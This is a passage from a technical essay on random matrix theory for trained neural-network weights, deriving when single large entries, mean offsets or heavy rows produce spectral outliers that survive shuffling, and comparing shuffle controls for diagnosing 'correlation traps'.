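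The theorem applies to a spike in a fixed position because Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation, but the remaining weights of a real layer are not Gaussian. Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters, in *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices*, derived the same threshold and outlier position differently. They increase one entry of a noise matrix and look for an eigenvector with a substantial component on the affected coordinates. The noise carries part of that component to the other coordinates and back, which makes the eigenvalue larger than the entry alone would. The equations have such a solution only when the entry is above the threshold. The argument is not rigorous, but it does not require Gaussian entries, and for large matrices it agrees with the methods that do.

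### How the noise helps

A lower bound on the largest eigenvalue explains the three terms in λ. For any unit vector v, λ₁ ≥ ‖Wv‖²/N.

- Put all the weight of v on column j. Counting only the entry w in that column gives w²/N.
- The rest of the column contains N − 1 noise entries, whose squares add up to about σ²N. Counting them raises the bound to w²/N + σ².
- Move some of the weight of v to the other columns, in proportion to the noise entries in row i. Those entries now reinforce w in row i, and the best such vector gives w²/N + σ²(1 + M/N).

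The last term, σ⁴M/w², comes from further adjustments of the same kind. It is small when the entry is very large. At the threshold it equals w²/N, and λ equals the bulk edge.

An entry just above the threshold is difficult to detect, since the distance from the edge is

λ − λ₊ = (|w|/√N − σ²√M/|w|)²,

which grows only quadratically at first. An entry 5 per cent over the threshold in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would put the eigenvalue at about 4.01σ², within the range of ordinary Tracy–Widom fluctuation. The last column of the table gives the size at which the predicted position passes the 99th percentile for a purely random matrix.

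| Matrix | Bulk edge | Threshold σ(NM)^(1/4) | Entry needed for a clear outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 200 | 4σ² | 14.1σ | 17σ |
| 784 × 200 | 2.27σ² | 19.9σ | 23σ |
| 1,000 × 250 | 2.25σ² | 22.4σ | 26σ |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 4σ² | 64σ | 69σ |
| 16,384 × 4,096 | 2.25σ² | 90.5σ | 96σ |

When an entry is well above the threshold, its outlier hardly changes between shuffles. For the entry of 128σ, the outlier varies by a few hundredths of σ², mostly because each shuffle puts different noise entries in that entry's row and column.

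These thresholds apply to the shuffled matrix, whose bulk follows the MP law. The original matrix can have a different bulk and therefore a different threshold. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give the extreme example of a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all equal, so a spike of any strength separates from them. In a 4,096 × 4,096 orthogonal matrix scaled to have entries of standard deviation σ, raising one entry by 32σ would lift one eigenvalue to about 1.64σ² while nearly all the others stayed at σ². After a shuffle, the bulk would extend to 4σ², and the raised entry would have no visible effect on the spectrum.

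### The fourth-moment boundary

Whether a random matrix is likely to contain an entry above the threshold depends on how fast the tail of its entry distribution falls. The expected number of such entries is

NM × P(|entry| > σ(NM)^(1/4)).

If the entries have a power-law tail, P(|entry| > x) ~ x^(−ν), the expected number above the threshold σ(NM)^(1/4) is proportional to (NM)^(1−ν/4). This number grows with the matrix if ν is below 4 and shrinks if ν is above 4. The size of the largest entry gives the same condition. The largest of NM draws is typically close to the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/(NM). That value is of order σ(NM)^(1/ν), which outgrows the threshold exactly when ν < 4.

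The fourth moment of the entries, the average of their fourth powers, also becomes infinite when ν falls to 4. It equals the integral of 4x³P(|entry| > x). If the tail probability falls as x^(−ν), the integrand falls as x^(3−ν), and the integral is finite only if ν > 4.

Biroli and colleagues derived the boundary by this comparison, but they acknowledge a gap in their argument. They first remove all the large entries, which leaves a matrix with ordinary edge behaviour, and then put back the ones below the threshold. Restoring any one of these would leave the edge behaviour unchanged, but there are too many of them for the known theorem on low-rank perturbations to apply. Biroli and colleagues conjectured that restoring them all also leaves it unchanged, and tested this on symmetric matrices with ν = 5 at sizes 200, 500 and 1,000. Among matrices whose largest element was below 95 per cent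 of the threshold, the largest eigenvalue closely followed the Tracy–Widom distribution.

Ding and Yang later supplied a proof for covariance-type matrices such as X. As Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, state the result, the largest eigenvalue has Tracy–Widom fluctuations around the edge if and only if

s⁴ P(|entry|/σ ≥ s) → 0 as s grows.

When s = (NM)^(1/4), the left-hand side is the expected number of entries above the threshold. The spectrum therefore has an ordinary edge exactly when this number tends to zero. Otherwise, for any fixed level above the edge, the probability that the largest eigenvalue exceeds it does not tend to zero.

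In 1988, Yin, Bai and Krishnaiah proved that the largest eigenvalue converges almost surely to the bulk edge if the fourth moment is finite, and Bai, Silverstein and Yin proved that a finite fourth moment is also necessary. Ding and Yang's condition is slightly weaker. They give an example of a distribution that satisfies it despite having an infinite fourth moment, with tail proportional to 1/(x⁴ log x). With this distribution, outliers keep appearing along a sequence of growing matrices, which rules out almost sure convergence, but they are improbable at any given large size. Ding and Yang's condition is the relevant one for examining a single layer, because the layer has only one size.

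Below the boundary, the largest entries determine the largest eigenvalues. Soshnikov (2004) proved this for symmetric matrices with ν < 2 in *Poisson Statistics for the Largest Eigenvalues of Wigner Random Matrices*. A vector that is nonzero only at the largest entry's row and column indices gives a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue, and the largest sum of absolute values in any row gives an upper bound. With tails this heavy, the largest entry dominates its row's sum, so both bounds are close to that entry's absolute value. Deleting its row and column and repeating the argument matches the second-largest eigenvalue to the second-largest entry, and so on.

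*Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché, 2007) extended the result to all ν < 4 and to rectangular matrices. In the notation used here, the k-th largest eigenvalue of X behaves like the square of the k-th largest entry divided by N. Let b be the size that one entry in NM is expected to exceed. Then the probability that Nλ₁/b² is at most x tends to exp(−x^(−ν/2)), a Fréchet distribution. For ν of 2 or more, the theorem requires entries with mean zero. A nonzero mean produces an eigenvalue of order N, while the largest entry produces one of order N^(4/ν−1), which grows faster than N only if ν < 2.

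The limit theorem keeps only the term w²/N, but the noise terms still matter at realistic sizes. Biroli and colleagues consider 500 series of financial returns with 1,000 observations each and ν = 3, where the MP edge is at 2.91 in units of the variance. A typical largest observation, (500,000)^(1/3) ≈ 79 standard deviations, makes the w²/N term 79²/1,000 ≈ 6.3. The full formula gives 7.9, close to the value of about 8 that they report.

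At ν = 4, the expected number of entries above the threshold tends to a constant, so however large the matrices are, some have outliers and others do not. If x⁴P(|entry|/σ > x) tends to C, at least one entry is above the threshold with probability 1 − e^(−C). Biroli and colleagues described the largest eigenvalue in this case as a mixture, lying at the edge when no entry exceeds the threshold and at a position set by the largest entry otherwise. *More Limiting Distributions for Eigenvalues of Wigner Matrices* (Diaconu, 2022) proved the corresponding theorem for symmetric matrices. For these matrices, in units where the edge is 2, an entry of relative strength x leaves the largest eigenvalue at 2 if x < 1 and moves it to x + 1/x otherwise.

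The entries of a trained layer are known, so one can compute σ from the bulk of them and count those above σ(NM)^(1/4), without estimating ν. This threshold takes the scale from σ and the architecture from N and M. Prakash and Martin reject thresholds on the largest weights as "necessarily ad hoc" because they depend on scale and architecture, but that objection applies to a cutoff such as "ten standard deviations", not to this one. They also object, correctly, that counting large weights cannot identify the harmful ones. Counting shuffled outliers cannot do so either, and they use a separate ablation test for it.

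### Student-t entries on either side of the boundary

Student's t distribution is a convenient test case because its tail index is its number of degrees of freedom, ν, and its standard deviation is √(ν/(ν − 2)). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the threshold is 64σ.

For ν = 3, the probability that an entry exceeds 64σ in absolute value is

(2/π)(arctan(1/64) − 64/4,097) ≈ 1.62 × 10⁻⁶.

Multiplying that probability by the 16,777,216 entries gives an expected count of about 27 entries above the threshold. For ν = 5, the probability is 4.92 × 10⁻⁹ and the expected count is 0.083, so about one matrix in twelve has at least one such entry.

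| Size of square matrix | ν = 3 | ν = 4 | ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| 4,096 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 0.083 |
| 16,384 | 54.3 | 1.5 | 0.041 |

With ν = 3, the largest entry in the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a median size of about 217σ, which puts the largest eigenvalue near 13.6σ². About five of the 27 entries are expected to lie between 64σ and 69σ, too close to the threshold to produce visible outliers. The extreme entries also inflate σ slightly, and excluding them lowers the variance by 2 per cent and raises the expected count to about 28.

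With ν = 5, the median largest entry is only about 42σ. The expected number of entries above the threshold falls in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling both dimensions only halves it. A square matrix would need around 280,000 rows for the expected number to fall to 0.01. A ν above the boundary therefore guarantees an ordinary edge only in the limit of infinite matrix size, and a shuffled layer of realistic size can still have an outlier by chance if its entries follow such a distribution.

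The exponent alone is not enough to predict the number of outliers. Biroli and colleagues report a 75.2 per cent probability that a symmetric 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ν = 5 has an entry above the threshold. Student-t entries with the same ν would give about 8 per cent at that size. The two distributions fall off at the same rate, but the one in the simulation has far more of its probability in the tail. At the boundary, ν = 4, the t distribution has C = 1.5, so 78 per cent of large matrices have at least one entry above the threshold. A distribution with the same exponent and C = 0.1 would give about 10 per cent.

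### The single-entry theorem

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, the February 2026 paper by Prakash and Martin, proves a condition of its own for an outlier to survive a shuffle. In the notation used here, it says that if

|w| > σ(√N + √M)

by a fixed proportion as the matrix grows, then the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix is above the bulk edge. The proof is the column bound used earlier for the extreme-entry matrix: λ₁ is at least w²/N wherever w lands, and under the stated condition w²/N is larger than the bulk edge.

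This is a sound argument, and it has an advantage over the rank-one calculation in that it makes no assumption about the other entries. It holds for every permutation, including the original arrangement, and not just for typical shuffles. But it uses only the first of the lower bounds above and ignores everything the noise contributes. The ratio of its condition to the rank-one threshold is

(√N + √M)/(NM)^(1/4) = (N/M)^(1/4) + (M/N)^(1/4),

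which is never less than 2. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each improvement in the bound brings the required size down:

| What the bound counts | Entry needed to pass the bulk edge |
|---|---|
| The entry alone (the theorem) | 128σ |
| The entry and the rest of its column | 111σ |
| The entry, its column and its row | 91σ |
| The full rank-one calculation | 64σ |

An entry of 128σ, which only just reaches the theorem's condition, already produces an eigenvalue more than 50 per cent above the edge.

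A remark after the paper's proof connects the condition to the phase transition for spiked random matrices. According to the remark, an eigenvalue separates from the bulk "precisely when" the squared strength of the spike, divided by N, equals σ²(1 + √(M/N))². That contradicts the result of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, in which separation begins when the same quantity equals σ²√(M/N). The value in the remark is the position of the eigenvalue at the transition, which appears to have been mistaken for the strength of the spike. For a square matrix, the two thresholds differ by a factor of four, or a factor of two in terms of the entry itself. The theorem is unaffected because it gives only a sufficient condition.

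However, most entries that produce outliers do not meet the theorem's condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. In the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with Student-t entries and ν = 3, about 27 entries exceed the rank-one threshold of 64σ, but only three or four exceed the 128σ that the theorem requires. The same paper also trains a digit classifier whose first layer has 784 inputs and 200 outputs. Its initial weights were PyTorch's defaults multiplied by 8, which gives σ ≈ 0.165. If σ had stayed at that value, the rank-one threshold would be about 3.3 and the theorem's condition about 7.0. The paper lists −14.78 and 5.67 among the extreme weights late in training. Both would produce outliers, but the theorem would predict only the first.

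### Can several moderate entries act together?

Prakash and Martin attribute most of the traps they observed to the combined squared size of several large or moderately large weights. Whether such weights can together produce an outlier depends on where the shuffle puts them.

Suppose that the only unusual entries in the matrix are k entries of size w, all in different rows and columns. Let S be the matrix that contains only these entries, with zeros elsewhere. For a unit vector v, each entry multiplies a different component of v, and each product is a separate component of Sv, so ‖Sv‖² is w² times the sum of k squared components of v. That sum cannot exceed 1. The strength of S as a spike is therefore |w| for any k, even though the combined squared size of the entries grows with k. Together the entries also add variance, which raises the bulk edge slightly instead of producing an outlier.

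Entries that share a row or column do combine, like the pairs of 20s in the earlier example. Whatever their signs, q entries of magnitude |w| in the same row or column act as a single spike of strength |w|√q. Two entries can together produce an outlier if each is between 71 and 100 per cent of the threshold, and more are needed if the entries are smaller.

Two given entries share a row or column after a random shuffle with probability

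(N + M − 2)/(NM − 1) ≈ 1/N + 1/M.

The term 1/M is the chance that two entries share a column, and 1/N is the chance that they share a row, so in a tall matrix most of these coincidences happen in columns. As in the birthday problem, k entries form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so it is much more likely that at least one pair shares a row or column than that any given pair does.

| Matrix | Chance that a given pair shares a row or column | Entries needed for an even chance that some pair does |
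|---|---|---|
| 200 × 200 | 1 in 100 | 13 |
| 784 × 200 | 1 in 160 | 16 |
| 1,000 × 250 | 1 in 200 | about 17 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 1 in 2,050 | 54 |
| 16,384 × 4,096 | 1 in 3,280 | 68 |

In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, five entries of 51σ, each at 80 per cent of the threshold, would produce an outlier in about one shuffle in 200. With 54 such entries, roughly half of all shuffles would have an outlier, just past 4.06σ². Entries of 42σ would produce a clear outlier only if three landed in the same row or column, or if they formed some rarer cluster of the same strength. It would take roughly 300 of them for this to happen in half of all shuffles.

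A small group of entries below the threshold therefore poorly explains an outlier that appears in every shuffle, though it would better explain one that appears in only some. For the 784 × 200 layer, where WeightWatcher found nine outliers late in training, pairs alone would account for that number only if the layer had about 54 entries just below the threshold. Even then, the count would typically vary by about three from one shuffle to the next. Prakash and Martin report only slight variation on repeated shuffling, which suggests that the outliers come from entries that are individually above the threshold.

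The paper's observation may still be right in a different sense. Entries between σ(NM)^(1/4) and σ(√N + √M) are too small for the single-entry theorem, so they look only moderately large by that standard, but each still produces an outlier on its own. A layer with several such entries would have several stable outliers and no single extraordinary weight, much as the paper describes.

The histogram of a layer's weights is a weak guide to whether any entry is large enough to make an outlier. Prakash and Martin note that the weights in affected layers can look roughly Laplacian, with density falling exponentially on both sides of zero. If the weights followed a Laplace distribution throughout, the largest in a 784 × 200 layer would typically be about 9σ, less than half the threshold, and the largest in a 4,096 × 4,096 layer about 12σ, against a threshold of 64σ. Such layers would have no outliers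 after a shuffle. But a handful of the 157,000 entries in the smaller layer can lie far outside a Laplace curve without visibly affecting its fit to the rest.

Large entries drawn from a power law also rarely share a row or column by chance. For ν < 2, Auffinger and colleagues prove that the chance that any row contains two entries close in order of magnitude to the largest one tends to zero as the matrix grows. For ν between 2 and 4, the chance that a given row has two entries over the threshold falls as N^(2−ν). Biroli and colleagues give this as the scaling for the number of such rows or columns, but the expected number over all N rows scales as N^(3−ν). That number stays constant at ν = 3 and grows for smaller ν, though it remains a vanishing share of the rows. In the Student-t example with ν = 3, about one matrix in six has two of its 27 or so over-threshold entries in the same row or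 column. Their outliers then merge, which lowers the outlier count.

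## How a nonzero mean makes an outlier

A matrix with no extreme entries can still have an outlier after every shuffle if the mean of its entries is slightly different from zero. Adding 0.2 to every entry of the same 1,000 × 250 matrix of standard normal noise gives a largest eigenvalue near 11.3. The pattern matrix also has a largest eigenvalue near 11.3, and its shifts were the same size, but half of them were negative. Shuffling removes the pattern matrix's outlier but not this one, because the shift is still 0.2 in every position after the entries move.

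### The offset as a rank-one spike

W is the sum of a constant matrix, with the mean m in every position, and a matrix of deviations from m. A global shuffle preserves m, so it rearranges the deviations and leaves the constant matrix unchanged.

The constant part has rank one because all its rows are equal. Its only nonzero singular value is its Frobenius norm, √(NM × m²) = |m|√(NM), which is the spike strength θ. Its singular vectors are constant too: every component is 1/√N on the left and 1/√M on the right. After a shuffle the deviations behave like noise with standard deviation σ, so the rank-one threshold σ(NM)^(1/4) applies. The offset produces an outlier when |m|√(NM) exceeds it, which simplifies to

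|m|/σ > (NM)^(−1/4).

The outlier then lies at

λ = m²M + σ²(1 + M/N) + σ⁴/(m²N).

In units of σ, this threshold is the reciprocal of the threshold for a single entry. As a matrix grows, a single entry must therefore be larger to produce an outlier, while a smaller nonzero mean is enough.

| Matrix | Mean at the threshold | Mean needed for a clear outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 200 | 7.1% of σ | 8.5% of σ |
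| 784 × 200 | 5.0% of σ | 5.8% of σ |
| 1,000 × 250 | 4.5% of σ | 5.2% of σ |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 1.6% of σ | 1.7% of σ |
| 16,384 × 4,096 | 1.1% of σ | 1.2% of σ |

Such a mean would be hard to see in a histogram. If the entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are normal with a mean of 1.6 per cent of σ, about 50.6 per cent of them are positive. But chance does not explain a mean this large, because the mean of 16.8 million independent entries has a standard error of σ/4,096, which puts the threshold 64 standard errors from zero. If a layer started with independent, mean-zero entries and now has such a mean, training shifted the mean.

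A cruder bound needs no assumption about the deviations. If v is the constant unit vector, ‖Wv‖²/N equals M times the average squared row mean, which is at least Mm². So λ₁ ≥ Mm² in every arrangement of the entries, including the original. Mm² exceeds the bulk edge when |m|/σ > 1/√N + 1/√M, or 3.1 per cent for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Like the single-entry theorem of Prakash and Martin, the bound gives a sufficient condition, with a cutoff at least twice the rank-one threshold.

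### Telling an offset from an extreme entry

Suppose one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has entries with mean σ/32, and another of the same size has mean-zero noise except for a single entry of 128σ. Both spikes have strength 128σ, so both shuffled matrices have an outlier at 6.25σ². Their spectra are essentially the same, but other measurements easily distinguish them.

| Measured on the shuffled matrix | Constant offset | Single extreme entry |
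|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the mean | 0.031σ | 0.000008σ |
| Outlier after subtracting the mean | gone | still at 6.25σ² |
| Share of the top singular vector along the constant direction | about 0.75 | about 0.0002 |
| Largest share on one coordinate | about 0.002 | about 0.75 |

The share along the constant direction is (Σvⱼ)²/M for a unit vector v with M entries. It is 1 for a constant vector and about 1/M for a random one. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also proved a formula for how closely the top singular vectors of the noisy matrix align with those of the spike. For a square matrix of Gaussian noise, it gives a share of 1 − σ²N/θ², which is where the 0.75 comes from. In a tall matrix, the right singular vector has fewer components and aligns better than the left. For a 784 × 200 matrix with a mean of 0.1σ, the share is 0.83 for the right vector and 0.62 for the left.

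A nonzero mean can cause an outlier even when the outlier's vector is not nearly constant. With a mean of 2 per cent of σ in the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the outlier lies at 4.25σ², clearly above the edge, but the constant direction's share of the vector's squared length is only 0.39. A random vector's share would be about 1,600 times smaller. When the mean is below the threshold for producing an outlier, the share tends to zero as the matrix grows.

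### Subtracting the mean

The remedy is to replace W by W − m before shuffling, which in NumPy is `W - W.mean()`. Because the shuffle preserves m, subtracting it afterwards gives the same matrix, so the centred and uncentred tests can use the same permutations. The permutation p-value also remains exact, since m does not depend on the arrangement. (Sign randomization removes the mean as well, apart from a chance remainder.)

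Centring can reveal structure that a nonzero mean hides. Adding 0.3 to every entry of the pattern matrix makes its largest eigenvalue about 23.8 both before and after a shuffle, so a test on the largest eigenvalue misses the pattern. After centring, the largest eigenvalue is 11.3 before the shuffle and about 2.3 after it, so the same test detects the pattern.

However, centring also limits the test to deviations from the mean, and the mean may be part of what the layer learned. The mean of the pattern matrix was zero because half of the row signs and half of the column signs were negative. If 90 per cent of each were positive instead, with shifts still 0.2 in size, the pattern would still be a rank-one matrix of strength 100, but its entries would have a mean of 0.128.

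| | Outliers in the original | Outliers after a shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Mean left in | one, near 11.3 | one, near 5.4 |
| Mean subtracted | two, near 6.1 and 2.6 | none |

If the mean is left in, part of the learned pattern survives the shuffle and could be mistaken for an anomaly in the entry values. Subtracting the mean ensures that nothing survives, but the original matrix then appears to contain two directions instead of one, because subtracting a constant from an uneven rank-one pattern leaves a matrix of rank two. Neither row of the table describes the layer adequately, which is a good reason to publish both, along with m/σ.

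Whether an offset matters to the network depends on what surrounds the layer. The offset adds m times the sum of the inputs to every output. If layer normalization comes next, it removes this added amount by subtracting the average across the outputs. A softmax also cancels it, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a plain network with ReLU activations, which are never negative, the sum of the inputs can be large, and the added amount may not be canceled.

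### Row means and column means

Individual columns can have nonzero means even when the mean of the whole matrix is zero. If we add 0.2 to every entry in half the columns of the 1,000 × 250 noise matrix and subtract 0.2 from every entry in the other half, the shifts again form a rank-one matrix of strength 100 and produce an outlier near 11.3. A global shuffle scatters the shifts across the columns and removes the outlier, as it did for the pattern matrix. The result belongs in the cell for outliers that the arrangement produced, although the arrangement is only a separate offset for each column. Row offsets behave the same way.

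If the column offsets have mean zero and standard deviation s, their strength is s√(NM), so they produce an outlier in the original matrix when s/σ > (NM)^(−1/4), the same threshold as for the overall mean. Offsets near this threshold are hard to spot in the row or column means. In the 1,000 × 250 matrix, noise alone makes the row means vary with a standard deviation of 0.063σ, while row offsets need a standard deviation of only 0.045σ to produce an outlier.

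Removing these offsets requires subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean, then adding m back once; subtracting m alone leaves them in place. Row and column means depend on how the entries are arranged, so this step must come after the shuffle and be applied to the original and every shuffled matrix. The p-value then remains exact. If the original still stands out, it contains more than row and column offsets.

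Principal component analysis normally subtracts the column means before computing a covariance matrix. The matrix X = WᵀW/N keeps them, so Prakash and Martin called it "un-centred" in their June 2025 paper. A standard covariance routine subtracts the means, which removes outliers that come from the overall mean or from column offsets in both the original and the shuffled matrix.

### The published explanations

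In the first detailed account of correlation traps, Martin and Hinrichs focus on the mean. They describe a layer with a trap as having an "anomalously large mean", and they write that an eigenvalue beyond the bulk after a shuffle implies an anomalously large mean entry. They also name one or a few very large entries and rank-one perturbations as sources of traps.

That implication is false. If one entry of the noise matrix is set to 100 and another, in a different row and column, to −100, the two cancel in the mean, but nearly every shuffle has two outliers near 11.3. A rank-one perturbation isn't enough to produce a trap either, since the pattern matrix contains one and a shuffle removes its outlier. An outlier's survival depends on whether the perturbation's values have a nonzero mean or include a few that are large enough.

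Martin and Hinrichs are more cautious about how to interpret a trap. They say a layer may undergo an "innocuous mean-shift", because training does not explicitly control the mean, and suggest that recentring may help. They say they do not fully understand where the traps come from, and they do not claim that every trap is associated with poor generalization.

The June 2025 paper by Prakash and Martin was less cautious, describing traps as rank-one or larger perturbations that cause a large shift in the mean of the weights. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* repeated this in February 2026, but the weights it lists for its digit classifier do not support that explanation. The most extreme weight in the first layer, −14.78, lowers the mean of 156,800 entries by about 0.00009. If σ had stayed at its initial value of about 0.165, the mean would have to reach 0.0083 in magnitude to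 produce an outlier, which would take about 88 weights of that size and sign. In general, a rank-one perturbation of strength θ shifts the mean by at most θ/√(NM), and it reaches that limit only if its singular vectors are constant.

The number of traps is further evidence against the mean as their cause. Centring subtracts a rank-one matrix, which changes the number of singular values above any given level by at most one. It could therefore remove at most one of the nine outliers that WeightWatcher found in that layer. In the transformer trained on modular addition, Prakash and Martin report between three and seven traps in each of eight weight matrices late in training. Constant offsets could account for at most eight of the 39 traps in total, one per matrix.

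The second layer of the digit classifier is a better candidate. It is a 200 × 200 matrix in which WeightWatcher found one trap on average, so an offset could explain the whole count. The most extreme weight listed is −4.68. At the layer's initial σ of about 0.33, its magnitude is 14.3σ, barely over the threshold of 14.1σ and short of the 17σ needed for a clear outlier. A mean of about 0.028 would be enough to produce a clear outlier. Centring the shuffled layer would show whether the mean or the large weight is responsible, unless the trap has a third source, such as several large weights that share a row or column.

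One version of the February paper's argument about generalization does not need a shifted mean. In this version, different random samples of the weights could have very different means, which is true of a matrix with a few extreme entries. In the extreme-entry matrix, a random sample of 1,000 entries has about a 1.2 per cent chance of including one of the 100s, which moves the sample mean by 0.1, or three standard errors. Adding 0.2 to every entry makes the mean larger but not less stable, because sample means then cluster around 0.2 as tightly as they previously clustered around zero.

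The later papers give more weight to extreme entries. In their May 2026 paper, Prakash and Martin attribute most traps to groups of large weights. They also distinguish localization, in which the singular vector is concentrated in a few coordinates, from condensation, in which one eigenvalue dominates even though its vector may be spread out. They illustrate condensation with the Curie–Weiss model of magnetism, whose matrix is a pure constant offset, with the same positive number in every position. They present this as an analogy and do not use it to explain the traps in their experiments. Martin, writing in November 2026, describes traps simply as localized.

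The detection rule stayed the same when the explanation changed. Martin notes that the shuffle preserves the "one-point statistics" of the weights, which include the mean. He expects no outliers if the entries have light tails, but this also requires the mean to be close to zero. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer with normally distributed weights and a mean of 3 per cent of σ would have an outlier near 6σ² in every shuffle. The rule would count this outlier as a correlation trap, even though its singular vector is spread over all 4,096 coordinates.

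## Choosing what the shuffle preserves

A global shuffle removes a spectral outlier whether it comes from learned correlation or from a single row of larger, independent entries, so it can't be used to distinguish the two. More restricted controls can, if they keep the larger entries in their row or preserve the size of the entry at each position.

### Four controls and their null hypotheses

| Control | What it keeps | Null hypothesis |
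|---|---|---|
| Global shuffle | The list of all NM entries | All entries are exchangeable |
| Row-wise shuffle | The list of entries in each row | The entries within each row are exchangeable |
| Column-wise shuffle | The list of entries in each column | The entries within each column are exchangeable |
| Sign randomization | The size of the entry at each position | Given the sizes, the signs are independent fair coin tosses |

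A row-wise shuffle permutes each row independently, so it keeps each row's mean and Euclidean norm but changes those of the columns. A column-wise shuffle does the reverse. Sign randomization keeps the norms of all rows and columns but not their means. The permutation p-value works for all four controls if we replace the B shuffles with B random draws from the chosen control.

Row-wise and column-wise shuffles have broader null hypotheses than a global shuffle. According to *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017), the column-wise null holds if the noise around each column's offset is independent and identically distributed within that column. Each column may have its own scale and offset, and the offsets may be correlated. The same holds for rows under a row-wise shuffle.

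In NumPy, the three new controls take one line each:

```
row  = rng.permuted(W, axis=1)                  # within each row
col  = rng.permuted(W, axis=0)                  # within each column
sign = W * rng.choice([-1, 1], size=W.shape)
```

Permuting whole rows or columns of a weight matrix W, or flipping their signs, does not work as a control because both operations multiply W by an orthogonal matrix, which leaves every singular value unchanged.

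Recording what the rows represent is also worthwhile, because orienting the matrix so that N ≥ M makes their meaning depend on the layer's shape. In a layer with 784 inputs and 200 outputs, each row holds the weights leaving one input and each column holds the weights entering one output neuron. In a layer with more outputs than inputs, rows and columns swap roles.

### One heavy row

An example is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent, mean-zero normal entries, with standard deviation 3σ in one row and σ everywhere else. That row holds 0.02 per cent of the entries, and its largest entry is typically about 11σ, far below the 64σ required for a single entry to produce an outlier in the spectrum.

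Write the heavy row as a vector r. Its contribution to X is rrᵀ/N, which has rank one and a single nonzero eigenvalue, ‖r‖²/N ≈ 9σ². The largest eigenvalue of X is therefore at least about 9σ², well above the bulk edge of 4σ². As with a single large entry, the rest of the matrix pushes it higher still. If a row has k times the usual scale, the outlier lies at

λ = k²σ²(M/N + 1/(k² − 1)), provided that k² > 1 + √(N/M).

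For a column with k times the usual scale, it lies at

λ = k²σ²(1 + (M/N)/(k² − 1)), provided that k² > 1 + √(M/N).

Baron treats outliers of this type as the effect of a spike in the population covariance, meaning one variable with a larger variance than the others. With k = 3 and N = M, the formula gives 9 × (1 + 1/8)σ² ≈ 10.1σ². In a square matrix, a scale 1.42 times the usual one is enough to pass the threshold. In a 1,000 × 250 matrix, a row needs more than 1.73 times the usual scale and a column more than 1.22 times.

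The four controls give different results:

- A global shuffle scatters the 4,096 larger entries over the whole matrix. They raise the average variance by 0.2 per cent, and the largest eigenvalue falls to about 4.0σ².
- A column-wise shuffle moves the one heavy-row entry in each column to a random row. The outlier vanishes again.
- A row-wise shuffle leaves the larger entries in their row, so the outlier stays at 10.1σ².
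- Sign randomization does not change the row's length, and the outlier stays at 10.1σ².

Someone who ran only the global shuffle would see the largest eigenvalue drop from 10.1σ² to 4.0σ², with the smallest p-value possible, and might conclude that the layer had learned correlations. There are none. The global shuffle correctly rejected exchangeability, which fails here because of unequal scale. (Unequal scale can itself be a product of training, for instance if one neuron came to matter more than the others, so the result does not rule out learning.)

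### Five causes against four controls

Each cause in the table is strong enough to produce an outlier in the original matrix. The heavy row and heavy column have mean-zero entries, each too small to produce an outlier alone. The spread pattern is a rank-one matrix θuvᵀ, where the unit vectors u and v each have many small components that sum to zero.

| Cause of the outlier | Global shuffle | Row-wise shuffle | Column-wise shuffle | Sign randomization |
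|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single extreme entry | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Mean offset | survives | survives | survives | vanishes |
| Heavy row | vanishes | survives | vanishes | survives |
| Heavy column | vanishes | vanishes | survives | survives |
| Spread low-rank pattern | vanishes | vanishes | vanishes | vanishes |

The mean offset survives every shuffle but not sign randomization, which averages it to about zero.

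The last row has exceptions when the components of u or v do not sum to zero. Let a be the share of v along the constant direction, (Σvⱼ)²/M, and let b be the corresponding share of u, (Σuᵢ)²/N. A row-wise shuffle keeps the row means, which form a rank-one matrix of strength θ√a. A column-wise shuffle leaves a rank-one matrix of strength θ√b, a global shuffle leaves one of strength θ√(ab), and sign randomization leaves none. Each of these matrices produces an outlier if its strength exceeds σ(NM)^(1/4).

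The uneven version of the pattern matrix from the previous section, with 90 per cent of the row signs and 90 per cent of the column signs positive, shows the effect. Here a = b = 0.64 and θ = 100. A global shuffle lowers the outlier from 11.3 to 5.4, as before, but a row-wise or column-wise shuffle leaves an outlier of strength 80, near 7.7. Sign randomization removes the outlier. Judged only by which controls the outlier survives, the pattern looks like a mean offset, but the drop in the outlier's position after shuffling distinguishes the two. If only the column signs were uneven, the outlier would survive a row-wise shuffle and no other control, which is also what happens when each row has its own constant offset.

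*Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) found that, in trained layers, the singular vectors with the largest singular values had means much larger than expected by chance. A learned pattern can therefore partly survive a row-wise or column-wise shuffle. Subtracting each row's mean before a row-wise shuffle removes the surviving part from both the original and the shuffled matrices. The p-value remains valid because a row-wise shuffle doesn't change the row means. The same applies to column means in a column-wise shuffle.

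### Combining the results

Sign randomization is a good place to start. If the outlier survives it, the sizes of the entries are enough to produce it, and the other controls help to locate the large ones:

- Survival under all three shuffles suggests one or a few extreme entries.
- Survival under the row-wise shuffle alone suggests a heavy row, and survival under the column-wise shuffle alone suggests a heavy column.
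- If none of the three shuffles preserves the outlier, the larger entries probably occupy a block that is confined in both directions.

One example of the block is a 20 × 20 group of entries of ±10σ, with random signs, in the 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix. The block's largest singular value is typically about 85σ, which puts an outlier near 4.3σ². Sign randomization preserves the outlier. A row-wise shuffle spreads the 20 large entries in each affected row across 4,096 columns. Each of those rows then acts as a spike of strength 10σ√20 ≈ 45σ, which is below the threshold of 64σ, so the outlier disappears. A column-wise shuffle has the same effect.

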